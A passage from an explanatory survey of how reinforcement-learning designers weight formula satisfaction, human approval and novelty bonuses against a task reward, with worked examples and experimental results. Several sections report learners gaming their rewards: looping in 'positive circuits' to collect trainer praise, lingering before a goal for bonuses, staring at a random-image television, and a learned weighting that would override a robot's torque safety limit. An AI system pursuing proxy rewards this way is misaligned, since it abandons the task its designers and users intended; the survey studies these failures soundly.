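| LCER, satisfaction reward only | 0.8; 30.8 | 0.0; −2.7 | 0.6; 13.2 |
| TLTL | – | 0.0; −4.0 | 0.0; 9.6 |
| BHNR | – | 0.0; −0.8 | 0.0; 35.8 |

Only CyclER satisfied the formula while also receiving the environment's reward. In the third row, where LCER had no bonuses to collect, it made some progress in FlatWorld and Buttons, so the bonuses probably drew it away from the task. In Zones it failed with or without bonuses, so the sparse reward was enough to make it fail. LCER used a λ of 1,000 throughout, while CyclER used 400, 200 and 100. CyclER therefore succeeded while giving more weight to the competing reward.

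The environment's reward also had its intended effect. In FlatWorld, a CyclER learner trained without it made 2.2 visits and collected a reward of 27.4, while one trained with it made 2.0 visits and collected 45.3. The learner trained with it made small detours through purple regions on its way round.

Varying λ in FlatWorld changed CyclER's behaviour abruptly. At λ = 100, it never reached the accepting state and collected a reward of 62.7 from the environment. At λ = 300 it made 2.0 visits to the accepting state and collected 37.2, and at λ = 400 it made 2.1 and collected 34.3. A threshold weight somewhere between w = 0.0033 and w = 0.01 would produce this jump followed by a flat stretch, although these are trained policies and may not be the best ones. The fall from 37.2 to 34.3 is too small to interpret, since the main experiment gave 45.3 at the same λ of 400.

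### Satisfaction first, cost second

Voloshin and colleagues avoid the multiplier by ranking the two objectives. They find the policies with the greatest possible probability of satisfying the formula, then choose the cheapest of those. (Their method has a λ too, but it balances the cost of reaching the final loop against the cost of going round it.)

The algorithm samples every action in every state of a simulator. It looks for groups of states where the learner can stay forever and keep visiting an accepting state, and excludes any action that risks leaving the group. It then plans the lowest-cost way to cycle within each group. Finally, it plans the route from the start that is most likely to reach one of these groups, using cost to break ties.

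In a version of Pac-Man where the learner had to collect food and always avoid a ghost, the algorithm found a good policy after about 11 samples of each action in each state, although the theory required about 350 for the first stage alone. The algorithm also learned to drive an underpowered car up a hill to a flag. A competing method failed at this task with only a sparse reward for satisfying the specification, but did fairly well once the experimenters added a hand-made shaped reward.

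This approach needs a finite set of states and a simulator that can start from any of them. CyclER gives up the strict ranking so that it can use deep reinforcement learning in continuous spaces, where this kind of planning is impractical.

### A bound that exists but is hard to know

*Formal Controller Synthesis for Continuous-Space MDPs via Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Lavaei, Somenzi and colleagues, 2020) keeps a single reward but makes it dense. The method covers tasks a robot can finish in a limited time. The learner's reward is the change in its potential, which depends on how many automaton transitions remain before success. Success has a potential of 1, and a parameter κ sets the difference in potential between being one transition short of success and being in a dead end.

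They prove that the dense reward has the same best policies as the sparse one when κ is below some positive threshold. κ matters here, despite the potential-based theorem, because a failed episode ends with whatever potential the robot has reached, so near misses earn partial credit. Setting the final potential to zero after a failure, as Grześ proposed, would remove that credit and preserve the best policies for any κ.

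For example, suppose a robot must visit rooms A, B and C in order without falling down the stairs. The formula for the potential gives 0 at the start, κ/3 after A, 2κ/3 after B and −κ/3 after a fall. One policy succeeds 90 per cent of the time and otherwise falls. Another succeeds 85 per cent of the time and otherwise runs out of time after visiting A and B. Their returns are

0.90 − 0.033κ  and  0.85 + 0.10κ

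The second policy overtakes the first when κ passes 0.375.

The proof assumes the worst case, in which every failure of the best policy ends in a dead end and every failure of the next-best policy is a near miss. The best policy still ranks higher if κ is below the difference between the two policies' probabilities of success, which is 0.05 here. This bound is safe but well below the true threshold.

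The bounds on κ and λ both require the weight on the added reward to be smaller than the gap in satisfaction divided by the largest difference that the added reward can make. A designer can usually calculate that difference, but the gap depends on how well the best policies perform in an environment whose workings are unknown, so finding it means solving much of the original problem. The gap can also be tiny, because the next-best policy may differ from the best in only one rarely visited state. If the learner can adjust its action probabilities freely, there may be no gap at all. Shah and colleagues note that their condition is sufficient but not necessary, and in practice they tune λ, for instance by raising it until the learner satisfies the formula often enough.

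Voloshin and colleagues point out that even unlimited samples from a simulator cannot establish whether a policy satisfies a formula, unless the designer knows a lower limit on the probability of any possible event. A robot that has crossed a bridge a million times without falling may still have a one-in-a-billion chance of falling each time, and if it keeps crossing for ever, it will eventually fall.

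An explicit limit lets designers calculate safe settings. Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, criticise earlier work for proving only that safe parameters exist, or for giving unnecessarily strict bounds. Their method uses only a logical reward, but it faces a similar trade-off because a learner can collect rewards at a few accepting states and then get stuck in a dead end. They show that the reward for each visit can safely be as large as 1 divided by the expected number of visits before a dead end. This expected number is at most the number of states divided by the smallest transition probability.

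One test used a frozen lake with 64 tiles and a smallest probability of 1/3, for which this worst-case limit is 1/192. The learner still found the best policy with a value of 0.1. In a smaller test, learning failed at 0.5 but worked at both 0.1 and 0.01, so a designer who is unsure can choose a somewhat lower value.

Lavaei and colleagues also tried their shaped reward on a simulated BMW 320i that had to steer around an obstacle on a two-lane road. The learner had no success in 10,000 episodes without shaping, but achieved convincing results in fewer than 5,000 with it. The learning algorithm was not guaranteed to find the best policy, so even a safe κ would not have guaranteed the result.

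### Ranking safety, target and comfort

*HPRS* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025) builds a ranking of requirements into a potential. In its main example, a car must not hit the walls (safety) and must complete a lap in time (target). It should also meet five comfort requirements: stay near the centre of the track, stay above a minimum speed, stay below a maximum speed, steer gently and change its controls smoothly.

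Each requirement gets a score between 0 and 1. The safety score S is all or nothing, while the target score T and the comfort scores C₁ to C₅ vary continuously. The potential is

S + S·T + S·T·(C₁ + C₂ + C₃ + C₄ + C₅)

A safe car halfway round the lap, with comfort scores that add up to 4, has a potential of 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.5. If it crashes, every term falls to zero. Comfort adds little at the start of the lap and more as the car nears the end, because the comfort scores are multiplied by the car's progress. This multiplication is a form of gating, which is also used in training language models.

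The learner receives the change in potential plus a base reward of 1 for reaching the target. Berducci and colleagues prove that, for episodes without discounting, adding the change in potential does not alter which policy is best for the base reward. But the base reward depends only on reaching the target. If the result holds exactly, a smooth lap and a jerky lap are equally good, and a car that finishes 95 per cent of its laps and crashes in the rest is better than one that finishes 94 per cent and never crashes. The intended ranking then has no effect on which policy is best and can only influence how the car learns.

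Two details of the method depart from the conditions of the theorem and bring back some of the influence of comfort and safety. First, the proof doesn't treat the final state separately, and the formula leaves that state's potential in the total. A crash leaves a potential of 0, while running out of time safely leaves at least 1, so crashing becomes worse than being late. Second, the four classic control tasks used a discount factor of 0.99, but the shaped reward omits this factor. As the previous section showed, the omission adds a small reward for being in states of high potential, here 1 per cent of the potential at each step.

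Berducci and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated tasks, including a lunar lander, a walking humanoid and two driving tasks. They report that learners trained with it learned faster and scored higher than those trained with other rewards derived from logic or with fixed-weight sums. Learners improved comfort where it was compatible with safety and the target, and otherwise ignored it. The method also worked on small physical racing cars. The main score gave 1 for safety, 1/2 for the target and up to 1/4 for comfort. Because this is the same ranking the method uses, the score is a fair test of whether the method achieves its aim but not of whether the ranking is right.

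### When the formula leaves something out

Even when a learner ranks the formula strictly above cost, the result depends on how well the formula expresses what is wanted. Voloshin and colleagues warn that "eventually" sets no deadline, and that their policy for the office and coffee room may take exponentially long to complete one loop. Another of their examples shows how cost can make the delay worse. A learner can follow a loop of two steps that cost 4 each, or a loop of three steps that cost 7, 7 and 4, and only the second contains the accepting state. Taking the second loop once in every thousand loops satisfies the formula at an average cost of 4.003 per step. Taking it once in every million lowers the average cost further and still satisfies the formula.

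This omission is easy to fix, because speed doesn't conflict with satisfying the specification. The designer can put a time limit in the formula or add a penalty for delay. Under a strict ranking, that penalty can be any size without making the robot less likely to complete the task.

The harm is greater when the missing requirement conflicts with the formula. If one policy satisfies the formula with probability 0.991 and another with 0.990, a strict ranking picks the first even if it uses a thousand times as much energy or does a thousand times as much damage. Raising the penalty for damage does not change this choice. In a weighted sum the penalty would count, but a large enough penalty may lead the learner to abandon the task.

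The Zones experiment shows a mild version of this, although it used a weighted sum. Its formula leaves out hazards, which appear only in the environment's reward. CyclER's robot lost 27.8 in penalties while doing its rounds, and the robots that never completed a round lost 4 or less. That may be acceptable if a hazard represents rough ground, but not if it represents a person. In that case, the formula should include "always avoid hazards".

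The same choice arises when a designer sorts requirements into classes. In the HPRS driving example, the maximum speed is a comfort requirement, so the car may exceed it if it can't otherwise finish the lap in time. That is reasonable on a race track, but on a public road the designer would have to move the speed limit up to the safety class.

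## Agents trained on a human trainer's feedback and a task reward

A person watching a learner can also supply a dense reward by pressing one key to approve of its last action and another to disapprove. This feedback arrives almost immediately and reflects the person's view of where the action will lead, whereas a reward for winning at chess arrives only when the game ends. But trainers make mistakes, get bored and often have low standards. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) therefore defined success by the task reward alone and looked for the best way to use a person's feedback alongside it.

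TAMER+RL builds on TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), an earlier method by the same researchers that learns from a trainer's feedback alone. A TAMER program fits a function H(s, a) that predicts how much the trainer would approve of action a in state s, then takes the action with the highest prediction. In Tetris and a driving task, TAMER programs learned much faster at first than ordinary reinforcement learners, but many of the ordinary learners later overtook them. TAMER+RL combines the two approaches by using an already fitted H to help an ordinary reinforcement learner.

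### Changing the reward or changing the choice

The ordinary learner in these experiments was a version of Sarsa, an algorithm that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and then carrying on as it currently behaves. After each step it moves Q(s, a) towards R + gQ(s′, a′), where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. Knox and Stone tried eight ways of bringing in H, and four worked well. With w as the mixing weight, they are:

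| Technique | How it uses the trainer's approval |
|---|---|
| Reward shaping | The reward becomes R + wH(s, a) |
| Q augmentation | Q(s, a) + wH(s, a) replaces Q(s, a), both in choosing actions and in updating |
| Action biasing | The learner picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) + wH(s, a), but updates Q from R alone |
| Control sharing | With probability w (at most 1), the learner takes the action with the highest H; otherwise it chooses for itself |

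Suppose an episode consists of one choice, in which going left earns a task reward of 10 and going right earns 8. The trainer mistakenly prefers right, so H is −1 for left and +1 for right. At w = 3, reward shaping and action biasing both score left at 7 and right at 11. With reward shaping, the learner stores these scores as its values, but with action biasing it stores 10 and 8 and adds the bias only when it chooses.

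When the designer reduces w below 1, the learner with action biasing switches to left, provided it has tried left at least once. The other learner keeps going right, because its value for right falls gradually from 11 to 8, while its value for left stays at 7 until it happens to try left again. Action biasing can therefore speed up learning by steering exploration, without changing the objective from which the learner calculates its values. But it still changes behaviour while w is large, and in longer tasks Q includes the effects of later biased choices, so the bias has to fade.

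In the experiments, w shrank by 2 per cent after each episode for every technique in the table except Q augmentation, which kept a constant weight. At that rate, w halves about every 34 episodes and is negligible after 500. Fading w also restores the original objective under reward shaping, but until then the learner maximises a different one.

### Results on two tasks

The 2010 experiments used the mountain car, which must rock back and forth between two hills to build up enough speed to climb one of them. It receives a reward of −1 for each step. Knox and Stone took H from two of 19 trainers, the best and one of middling skill, and ran each technique at least 30 times, with 500 episodes per run. Action biasing earned the most reward over the whole run with both trainers, followed by control sharing. Most of the techniques that beat Sarsa after 500 episodes still beat it when Knox and Stone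 gave Sarsa 1,000 episodes.

Potential-based shaping, which used the highest H in each state as that state's potential, was the least influential technique. Knox and Stone suggest that a trainer's feedback mostly indicates how the actions available in a state compare, and gives little information about which states are better. If so, a potential that depends only on the state discards most of the information in the feedback.

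The learner's initial values also mattered. If all values start at 0 and every step gives a reward of −1, experience can only lower them. When the learner tries the actions that the trainer recommends, their values fall, and the untried actions then look better. Starting every value at about −120, roughly the return of a good driver, avoided this and improved nearly every technique.

*Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) repeated the comparison for the four successful techniques and added a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. In both tasks, action biasing and control sharing beat Sarsa alone and the trainer's model alone, over the whole run and at its end. In the pole task, Q augmentation did the same by a smaller margin, while reward shaping made no significant difference, even at the best weight tested.

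The earlier paper had reported only the best weight for each technique, which an engineer would not know in advance. The later one varied w and compared how each technique did at its worst weight, how wide a range of weights helped, and whether the same weight worked in both tasks. Action biasing and control sharing did best on these measures too, followed by Q augmentation and then reward shaping. Techniques did better the more directly they affected the choice of action and worse the more they interfered with the value updates. This pattern is consistent, but it comes from two small simulated tasks and one learning algorithm, and one of the experimenters trained the model for the pole.

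A weight that fades on a fixed schedule doesn't suit a trainer who wants to step in halfway through. For that case, Knox and Stone made w depend on how recently the trainer had given feedback in similar situations. In the mountain car task, the weight for action biasing could reach 100, so an overlap of 0.9 with recently trained situations would give w = 90, and an overlap of 0.05 would give w = 5. Every version tested beat Sarsa alone, but with only three runs of each, the differences were not statistically significant.

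### Trainers who mostly praise

Adding approval to the reward is also a problem because most people praise more than they criticise. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone examined feedback from 46 people who had trained TAMER programs to play Tetris or drive the mountain car. Of these, 45 gave more praise than criticism and one gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave mostly praise even though their programs couldn't clear ten lines in a game.

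A learner that adds up this praise may find what Knox and Stone call a positive circuit, a sequence of moves that returns to its starting point and earns net approval. Like the shuttle in the corridor, a circuit can be worth more than finishing, because finishing ends the praise. Without discounting, the circuit's value is infinite. At g = 0.99, a circuit that earns an average of 0.5 per step is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50, while one press of the approval key when the learner reaches the goal adds only 1.

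One experiment tested the effect of discounting by training mountain-car learners without the task reward, using only models that predicted the approval of 19 trainers. At a discount factor of g = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible result, in which the car had not reached the goal when the episode was cut off after 400 steps. At g = 0.99, 18 of them did. With every trainer's model, the learner collected more approval at g = 1 than at g = 0. Some learners at g = 1 drove well for hundreds of episodes before they deteriorated, so an early check would have missed the problem.

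Those trainers had originally taught programs that used g = 0, and might have given different feedback to a more far-sighted learner. In a further experiment, 42 people therefore trained a simulated robot in a small maze, with the discount factor fixed before training began. Success again fell as g rose. The drop from g = 0 was statistically significant at g = 0.9 but not at g = 0.7. Positive circuits existed in 35 of the 42 reward models, including half of those from trainers who had mostly criticised. One trainer in the g = 0.9 group complained that the robot responded only to the punishment key.

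Setting the discount factor g to 0 removes the problem, because the learner then takes whichever action has the highest immediate approval. But the trainer then has to teach the right action in every state. A learner with a high discount factor can work out its own route from a reward at the goal, and find another if something blocks the first.

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found a way to keep some of that foresight. They made the task continuous, so the learner went on from the goal to a new start and later approval still counted towards the moves that had reached the goal. People successfully trained far-sighted learners this way in several studies. However, the excess of praise caused trouble again when the learner updated its values for nearby states more often than for distant ones.

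A task reward that penalises each time step can also prevent circuits, if the weight on approval, w, is small enough. In the mountain car, a circuit with an average approval of 0.5 receives 0.5w − 1 per step. Without discounting, and if no other circuit receives more, the threshold for w is 2. If w starts at 10 and shrinks by 2 per cent per episode, it takes 80 episodes to fall below that threshold.

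### Feedback as evidence about which action is right

In *Policy Shaping* (2013), Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues argued that when a trainer says "right", the learner should treat this as evidence that the action was the best one available, instead of adding it to a total. Action biasing and control sharing partly do this, but they still turn the feedback into a number whose scale or influence somebody has to choose.

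Their algorithm, Advise, uses an estimate of C, the probability that a label is correct. If D is the number of "right" labels an action has received minus the number of "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is right is

Cᴰ / (Cᴰ + (1 − C)ᴰ)

With C = 0.8, one "right" gives 0.8, two give 0.94 and three give 0.98. A "right" and a "wrong" cancel out and give 0.5. If C is 0.5, the labels are no better than chance and the result is always 0.5. More praise makes the learner surer of an action, but the learner gains nothing by repeating its actions to collect more praise.

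Advise then multiplies these probabilities by the learner's own estimates, based on the task reward, of how likely each action is to be best. (When it compares several actions, it assumes that only one is correct.) Suppose the trainer has approved of going left once, with C = 0.8, while the learner's experience gives left a probability of 0.3 and right 0.7. The products are 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for left and 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for right, so the learner goes left 63 per cent of the time. If experience later lowers its estimate for left to 0.02, it goes left about 8 per cent of the time. Nobody has to set a mixing weight or a schedule for reducing it, because each source's influence depends on how strongly its probabilities favour one action.

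Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with three of Knox and Stone's techniques on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. The table gives the total reward over 300 episodes, scaled so that the same learner without feedback scores 0. Each cell gives the Pac-Man score, then the Frogger score.

| Feedback | Advise | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action labelled, all correctly | 0.77; 0.45 | 0.58; 0.16 | 0.34; 0.07 | 0.54; 0.11 |
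| Every action labelled, 55% correctly | −0.01; 0.02 | −0.33; 0.05 | −2.87; −0.32 | −0.47; 0.00 |
| 10% of actions labelled, all correctly | 0.21; 0.16 | 0.16; 0.04 | 0.01; 0.02 | 0.14; 0.03 |
| 50% of actions labelled, 80% correctly | 0.13; 0.22 | 0.25; 0.09 | −0.18; 0.01 | 0.17; 0.05 |

Advise scored highest in six of the eight cases and never fell much below the learner without feedback. Reward shaping also produced positive circuits, this time alongside a task reward. When feedback was rare or often wrong, a Frogger learner could loop forever if a label was worth more than 1 point, the game's penalty for each step, so the experimenters had to keep the value at 1. In Pac-Man, the learner moved back and forth between neighbouring cells until the ghost came near.

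In a larger Frogger game with over 33,000 states, the other three techniques had almost no effect because their settings suited the smaller game and the feedback's influence faded too soon. Advise still helped because its only setting describes the trainer and doesn't depend on the game's size.

The comparison favours Advise in one respect, because the trainer was a program that made errors at random, as the formula assumes, and Advise knew the true error rate. Real trainers err towards praise, so a "right" from them is weaker evidence than a "wrong", and a single C can't capture that difference. Advise also lost most of its benefit when C was estimated at 0.55 and the true value was 0.8. An estimate of 1.0 sped up learning in these games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimates can lead to a worse final policy, especially when feedback is scarce.

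Later researchers adopted this interpretation. *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018) takes as established that criticism and praise are more efficient as information about the policy than as reward. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz extended the method to use neural networks, which estimate whether an action is right in states where the trainer has given no label. In simulation, the extended method matched or beat the alternatives on average.

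### When the person's feedback defines success

All these combinations assume that the coded reward is the specification signal and the feedback is only help, but often the feedback is the specification signal. Knox and Stone give the example of a woman who teaches a robot to come to her by rewarding each move in the right direction. She alone decides what counts as success, so any reward a programmer wrote beforehand is a guess at what she wants.

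In that case, fading the feedback is a mistake. Suppose the programmer rewards speed, and the owner disapproves whenever the robot takes a short cut across her flower bed. With action biasing and a weight that shrinks by 2 per cent per episode, the weight on her feedback has fallen by 99 per cent after 228 episodes, and the robot goes back to crossing the flower bed. To prevent this, the weight on her feedback must stay high, or the coded reward must fade instead.

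Advise doesn't solve this problem either. It multiplies the two sets of probabilities, which makes sense if both are evidence about the same best action. Here the coded reward and the owner favour different actions. The robot's choice should depend on whose wishes count, but under Advise it depends on which source has supplied more evidence.

The owner's feedback defines the task only under some interpretation, such as "this was the right move just now". If the designer instead treats her total approval as the specification, and she praises most moves, a far-sighted robot may earn more by circling her than by reaching its goal. SCAR, which divides a language model response's score among its phrases, avoids this problem in another way. Without discounting, the shares add up to a fixed total, so small approvals along the way can't increase a response's total reward.

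## Atari players with a bonus for novelty

A program can also generate its own dense reward, without a human trainer. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, points are so rare that a learner making random moves hardly ever scores. The program can give the learner an exploration bonus, or intrinsic reward, for reaching states that are new to it. Continuing to reach new states makes the learner more likely to find one that scores points, and it can then learn from the score.

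The simplest bonus shrinks with each visit to a state, perhaps from 1 on the first visit to 1/2 on the second and 1/3 on the third. Atari screens vary too much for counting visits to work well, so researchers often use random network distillation (RND). In RND, a fixed neural network with random settings turns each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict that list. The bonus is the size of the prediction error, which is large for unfamiliar screens and shrinks as the second network trains on them.

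This kind of bonus can also draw the learner away from its task. Forbes and colleagues describe an experiment by Yuri Burda and colleagues that rewarded a learner for reaching places where it was bad at predicting what would happen next. When the experimenters put a television showing random images in a maze, the learner stayed to watch it. Someone training a program to play Pokémon had a similar problem with the game's flickering bushes.

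### Why one weight does not suit every game

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, start from the usual objective, R + λF, where R is the game score, F is the bonus and λ is the mixing weight w.

The threshold weight can differ greatly between games. Suppose the best play in one game scores 100 points, while a player who only wanders scores nothing but collects 50 more units of bonus. Wandering becomes best when w passes 2. If the best play in another game scores 1 point and the bonuses are the same, the threshold is 0.02. Choosing a tiny weight for every game doesn't solve the problem, because if a game has a few easy points near the start and many more further on, the learner may never leave the easy ones.

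Chen and colleagues tried several weights on a handful of games, and no weight helped consistently. A bonus about as large as the score greatly improved results in *James Bond* but made them worse in *Yars' Revenge*. Researchers regard *James Bond* as easy to explore, yet a large bonus worked better there than a small one, so a designer could not have guessed the right weight from the type of game.

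With the same bonus weight in all 61 games, RND was no better overall than training on the score alone. The estimated probability that an RND run would beat a score-only run was 0.49 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.46 to 0.52). RND did much better in *Montezuma's Revenge* and much worse in some games where points were easy to find.

### Setting the weight by comparing two policies

Chen and colleagues propose Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), which adjusts the weight during training. It aims to find the policy with the highest combined return among those with the highest possible game score. This ranks game score strictly above the novelty bonus, just as Voloshin and colleagues ranked satisfying a logical formula above cost.

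Nobody knows the best possible score in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy on the score alone and uses it as the standard. It turns the requirement into a multiplier, m, which increases the reward for scoring. The other policy, trained with the bonus, then maximises

(1 + m)R + F

Dividing by 1 + m gives a mixing weight of w = 1/(1 + m). Training starts with m = 0.5, so w is about 0.67. If m rises to 4, w falls to 0.2.

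Training alternates between two stages. In one, the policy with the bonus plays, and the score-only policy learns from what happens. This lets the score-only policy learn from rewards that it might never have found itself. In the other stage, the score-only policy plays and the policy with the bonus learns. EIPO changes stage when the current one stops producing improvement. Each time the policy with the bonus finishes its turn to learn, EIPO updates the multiplier:

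new m = old m − 0.005 × (score with the bonus − score without it)

EIPO raises m when the policy with the bonus scores worse, so the bonus counts for less, and lowers m when that policy scores better, so the bonus counts for more. It uses estimated scores and limits the size of each change.

Using one policy's experience to train the other works only if the two behave similarly, so the algorithm limits how far they can diverge in each update. An existing method, Decoupled-RND, also keeps two policies similar but doesn't require equal scores. Chen and colleagues compared both Decoupled-RND and ordinary RND with rescaled scores against score-only training, and Decoupled-RND did no better than ordinary RND. This suggests that requiring equal scores accounts for much of EIPO's advantage.

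A small navigation test shows how the multiplier, m, changes during training. The learner earned 1 point for each step it spent at a scoring spot at the top of a map. In every episode, dots appeared at new random positions along a corridor at the bottom, so they kept producing a novelty bonus. Ordinary RND learners went after the dots and did worse than learners with no bonus. With EIPO, m fell for about the first 500,000 steps, which encouraged exploration. It levelled off once the learner found the scoring spot, and rose after about a million steps.

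### Results on 61 games

Chen and colleagues trained each method at least five times per game, for about 49 million frames in most games. The probability that an EIPO run would beat a score-only run was 0.65, with an interval of 0.62 to 0.67. EIPO also beat each version of RND more often than not. One version reduced the bonus on a fixed schedule, much as Knox and Stone did with human feedback, and EIPO's probability of beating it was 0.59.

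A fixed schedule is based on the assumption that every game needs less exploration as training goes on. The multiplier rose over time in most games, but in *Carnival* it fell late in training while the score jumped. EIPO also outperformed RND in the games for which Chen and colleagues had tuned RND's weight individually, so part of its advantage probably comes from changing the weight during training.

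The gain came mainly from games where the ordinary bonus hurt performance. In the games where RND already beat score-only training, EIPO's average normalised score was 436, compared with 427 for RND with rescaled scores. EIPO's confidence interval alone ran from 109 to 875, so we can conclude very little from the difference.

EIPO still has its own settings, including the starting multiplier and the size of its updates. Chen and colleagues used the same values in every game, but when they replaced RND with another bonus, the gains were less consistent. They could not tell whether the new bonus was worse or the settings did not suit it.

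### A separate weight for every state and action

A bonus may help in one part of a task and do harm in another, and a single weight can't allow for that. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, replace it with a learned function, z(s, a), which gives a weight for taking action a in state s. The reward becomes

R(s, a) + z(s, a)F(s, a)

Learning alternates between two levels. At the lower level, the learner improves its policy for this combined reward while the weights stay fixed. At the upper level, the algorithm adjusts the weights so that the resulting policy earns more of R alone.

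Suppose a pole is leaning to the right, and pushing the cart right would keep it from falling, but the shaped reward for that push is −0.1. A higher weight makes the learner push right less often, so the pole falls more often and R goes down. The upper level therefore lowers the weight. If the weight reaches −1, the penalty of −0.1 becomes a bonus of 0.1.

The difficulty is estimating how a change in the weights would change the policy. Hu and colleagues tried three ways to do it. The first gives the weights to the policy as an input, so the algorithm can calculate the policy's response to them directly. The second traces the effect of the weights through the latest policy update, and the third also traces it through earlier updates.

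In the pole-balancing task, the only task reward was −1 when the pole fell, and an episode lasted at most 200 steps. When the shaped reward penalised pushes that straightened the pole, simply adding it to the task reward gave poor results throughout training. In the version with continuous actions, the two methods that trace policy updates learned negative weights and kept the pole up for about 180 steps, close to the result with no shaped reward. The method that uses the weights as an input reached 130 steps. With random shaped rewards between −1 and 1, that method did best in the same version, at about 170 steps.

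A single learned weight worked better than the full weight function when the shaped reward was helpful everywhere or harmful everywhere, because learning was faster. The full function's separate weights helped when the shaped reward was right for a pole leaning one way and wrong for a pole leaning the other. The full function is therefore worth using only if the quality of the shaped reward varies from state to state.

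### Paying the bonus and taking it back

Forbes and colleagues leave the weight alone and change the bonus, so that it can't affect which policy is best. Let Uₜ be the discounted total of the bonuses still to come in an episode, starting from step t. The bonus at that step is then

Fₜ = Uₜ − gUₜ₊₁

This is the potential-based form from the bicycle section, with a potential of −U. The designer doesn't need to know U, since the learner receives F as usual. The end of the episode breaks the guarantee, because the total bonus still depends on what the learner did.

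The remedy is to scale up each earlier bonus to offset discounting, then subtract the total at the last step. With g = 0.99, a bonus of 1 at the start of an episode becomes a deduction of about 2.73 a hundred steps later. From any point in the episode, future bonuses and their deductions cancel, leaving only the deduction for bonuses already received, which no later action can change. The proof requires each bonus to depend only on actions up to that moment. RND meets this condition, but a bonus for having many options open in future generally doesn't.

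Forbes and colleagues tested the idea in a small grid world where the learner had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal worth 1. The bonus was the weight divided by the number of visits to the current state in that episode. At g = 0.995, waiting one step beside the goal lowers the value of reaching it by 0.005. With a weight of 0.025, a learner that has just reached that square for the first time gets bonuses of 0.0125, 0.0083 and 0.00625 for its first three steps of waiting. Each bonus is larger than 0.005, so the learner gets a higher return by waiting three steps before finishing.

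The table gives the average number of steps per episode after learning, then the number of training steps, in millions, needed to reach that average. The three converted bonuses also subtract the average bonus from each individual bonus.

| Bonus | g = 0.99, weight 0.005 | g = 0.995, weight 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9; 2.95 | did not learn |
| Ordinary | 37.3; 1.46 | 62.0; 6.07 |
| Deducted at the end | 36.4; 1.67 | 51.2; 1.26 |
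| Deducted after 10 steps | 36.8; 1.85 | 38.0; 1.19 |
| Deducted after 1 step | 36.9; 0.87 | 37.5; 1.67 |

In the right-hand column, the learner with the ordinary bonus reached the goal but took far longer than necessary. All three conversions shortened the route, although the learner with deductions at the end still took 51 steps. The theorem covers the best policy, which training had not found. The version with deductions at the end failed to learn in this setting when the average was not subtracted. Forbes and colleagues had warned that a large deduction at the end can teach a learner to avoid the later parts of an episode, where the goal is.

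### When no weight can do harm

A bonus needs no conversion if every policy that is best for the task also earns the largest possible bonus. Adding the bonus at any non-negative weight then leaves the set of best policies unchanged, because every other policy does worse on the task and none earns more bonus. This condition always holds when the bonus and the task reward are equivalent, meaning that they rank all policies in the same order.

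Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, describe a memory task of this kind. The program shows the learner ten symbols on a fixed schedule, which it must repeat in reverse order. The first mistake ends the episode. The learner can't seek out new symbols and can prolong the episode only by answering correctly. They note that the bonus and the task reward rank policies identically here, so adding the bonus can't change the ranking. In their experiments, neither of two novelty bonuses made a substantial difference.

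Few exploration problems satisfy the condition. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, a player can usually see more of the game by taking a detour than by going straight for the points.

### Weights in recent practice

Chen and colleagues hoped that EIPO would become a standard part of reinforcement learning. In 2026, Malegaonkar and colleagues still used a fixed weight, 0.03, which they found by trying several values. Neither of their two bonuses, E3B and NovelD, was potential-based. The weights they list from earlier papers range from 0.000003 to 100, partly because those papers scale the bonus differently. When they raised their weight from 0.03 to 0.1, success fell from about 22 per cent to zero in both learners they tried, with one run of each.

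The right weight may also depend on the learner's memory, because finding something new is of little use to a learner that can't remember it. In one task, the learner had to find an invisible path by trial and error, and each wrong step sent it back to the start. The E3B bonus raised the success rate from 16 to 56 per cent for a learner with a RetNet memory network, but only from 14 to 18 per cent for one with a GRU, an older type. Trying weights across a tenfold range did not close this gap.

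### What the task reward must provide

EIPO and the method of Hu and colleagues both evaluate the bonus by its effect on the task reward, so they need that reward to appear during training. Pole balancing suits them because an untrained learner drops the pole constantly and receives −1 each time. In a game where no policy has scored, every task return is zero, so the upper level of Hu and colleagues' method has no basis for changing its weights, and EIPO's two policies have equal scores.

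A task reward can also mislead a learner that hasn't yet reached the goal. In the invisible-path task, Malegaonkar and colleagues added a penalty of 1/128 for each wrong step. The penalty didn't change the best policy, because a learner that knows the path makes no wrong steps. But without a bonus, every learner settled into safe moves, and none reached the goal in 20 million steps. With either bonus, learners typically reached it within a few thousand steps.

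EIPO might at first make this problem worse. A policy that avoids wrong steps has a task return of zero, while one that explores has a negative return until it finds the goal. The update rule would therefore raise m and weaken the bonus just when the learner needs it. EIPO could still succeed if the exploring policy found the goal before the bonus became too weak.

A bonus can hurt performance when the task reward guides the learner well. Malegaonkar and colleagues also tried giving a reward of 0.1 for each step of progress along the invisible path. With this reward, adding E3B reduced average success across the five memory designs from 49 to 39 per cent. An automatic method would have enough evidence to reduce the bonus's weight here, because the task reward arrives often and measures real progress.

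The task reward must also include everything the designer cares about. Hu and colleagues tested their method on five simulated robots, using a shaped reward that favoured low torque, the turning force at the joints. Earlier researchers had limited torque for safety, but Hu and colleagues measured success only by the original task reward. For two of the robots, the method learned to increase torque. That was correct for the experiment, but on a real robot with fragile joints, the same method would learn to override the safety limit.

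## Driving and traffic controllers: what their reward weights imply

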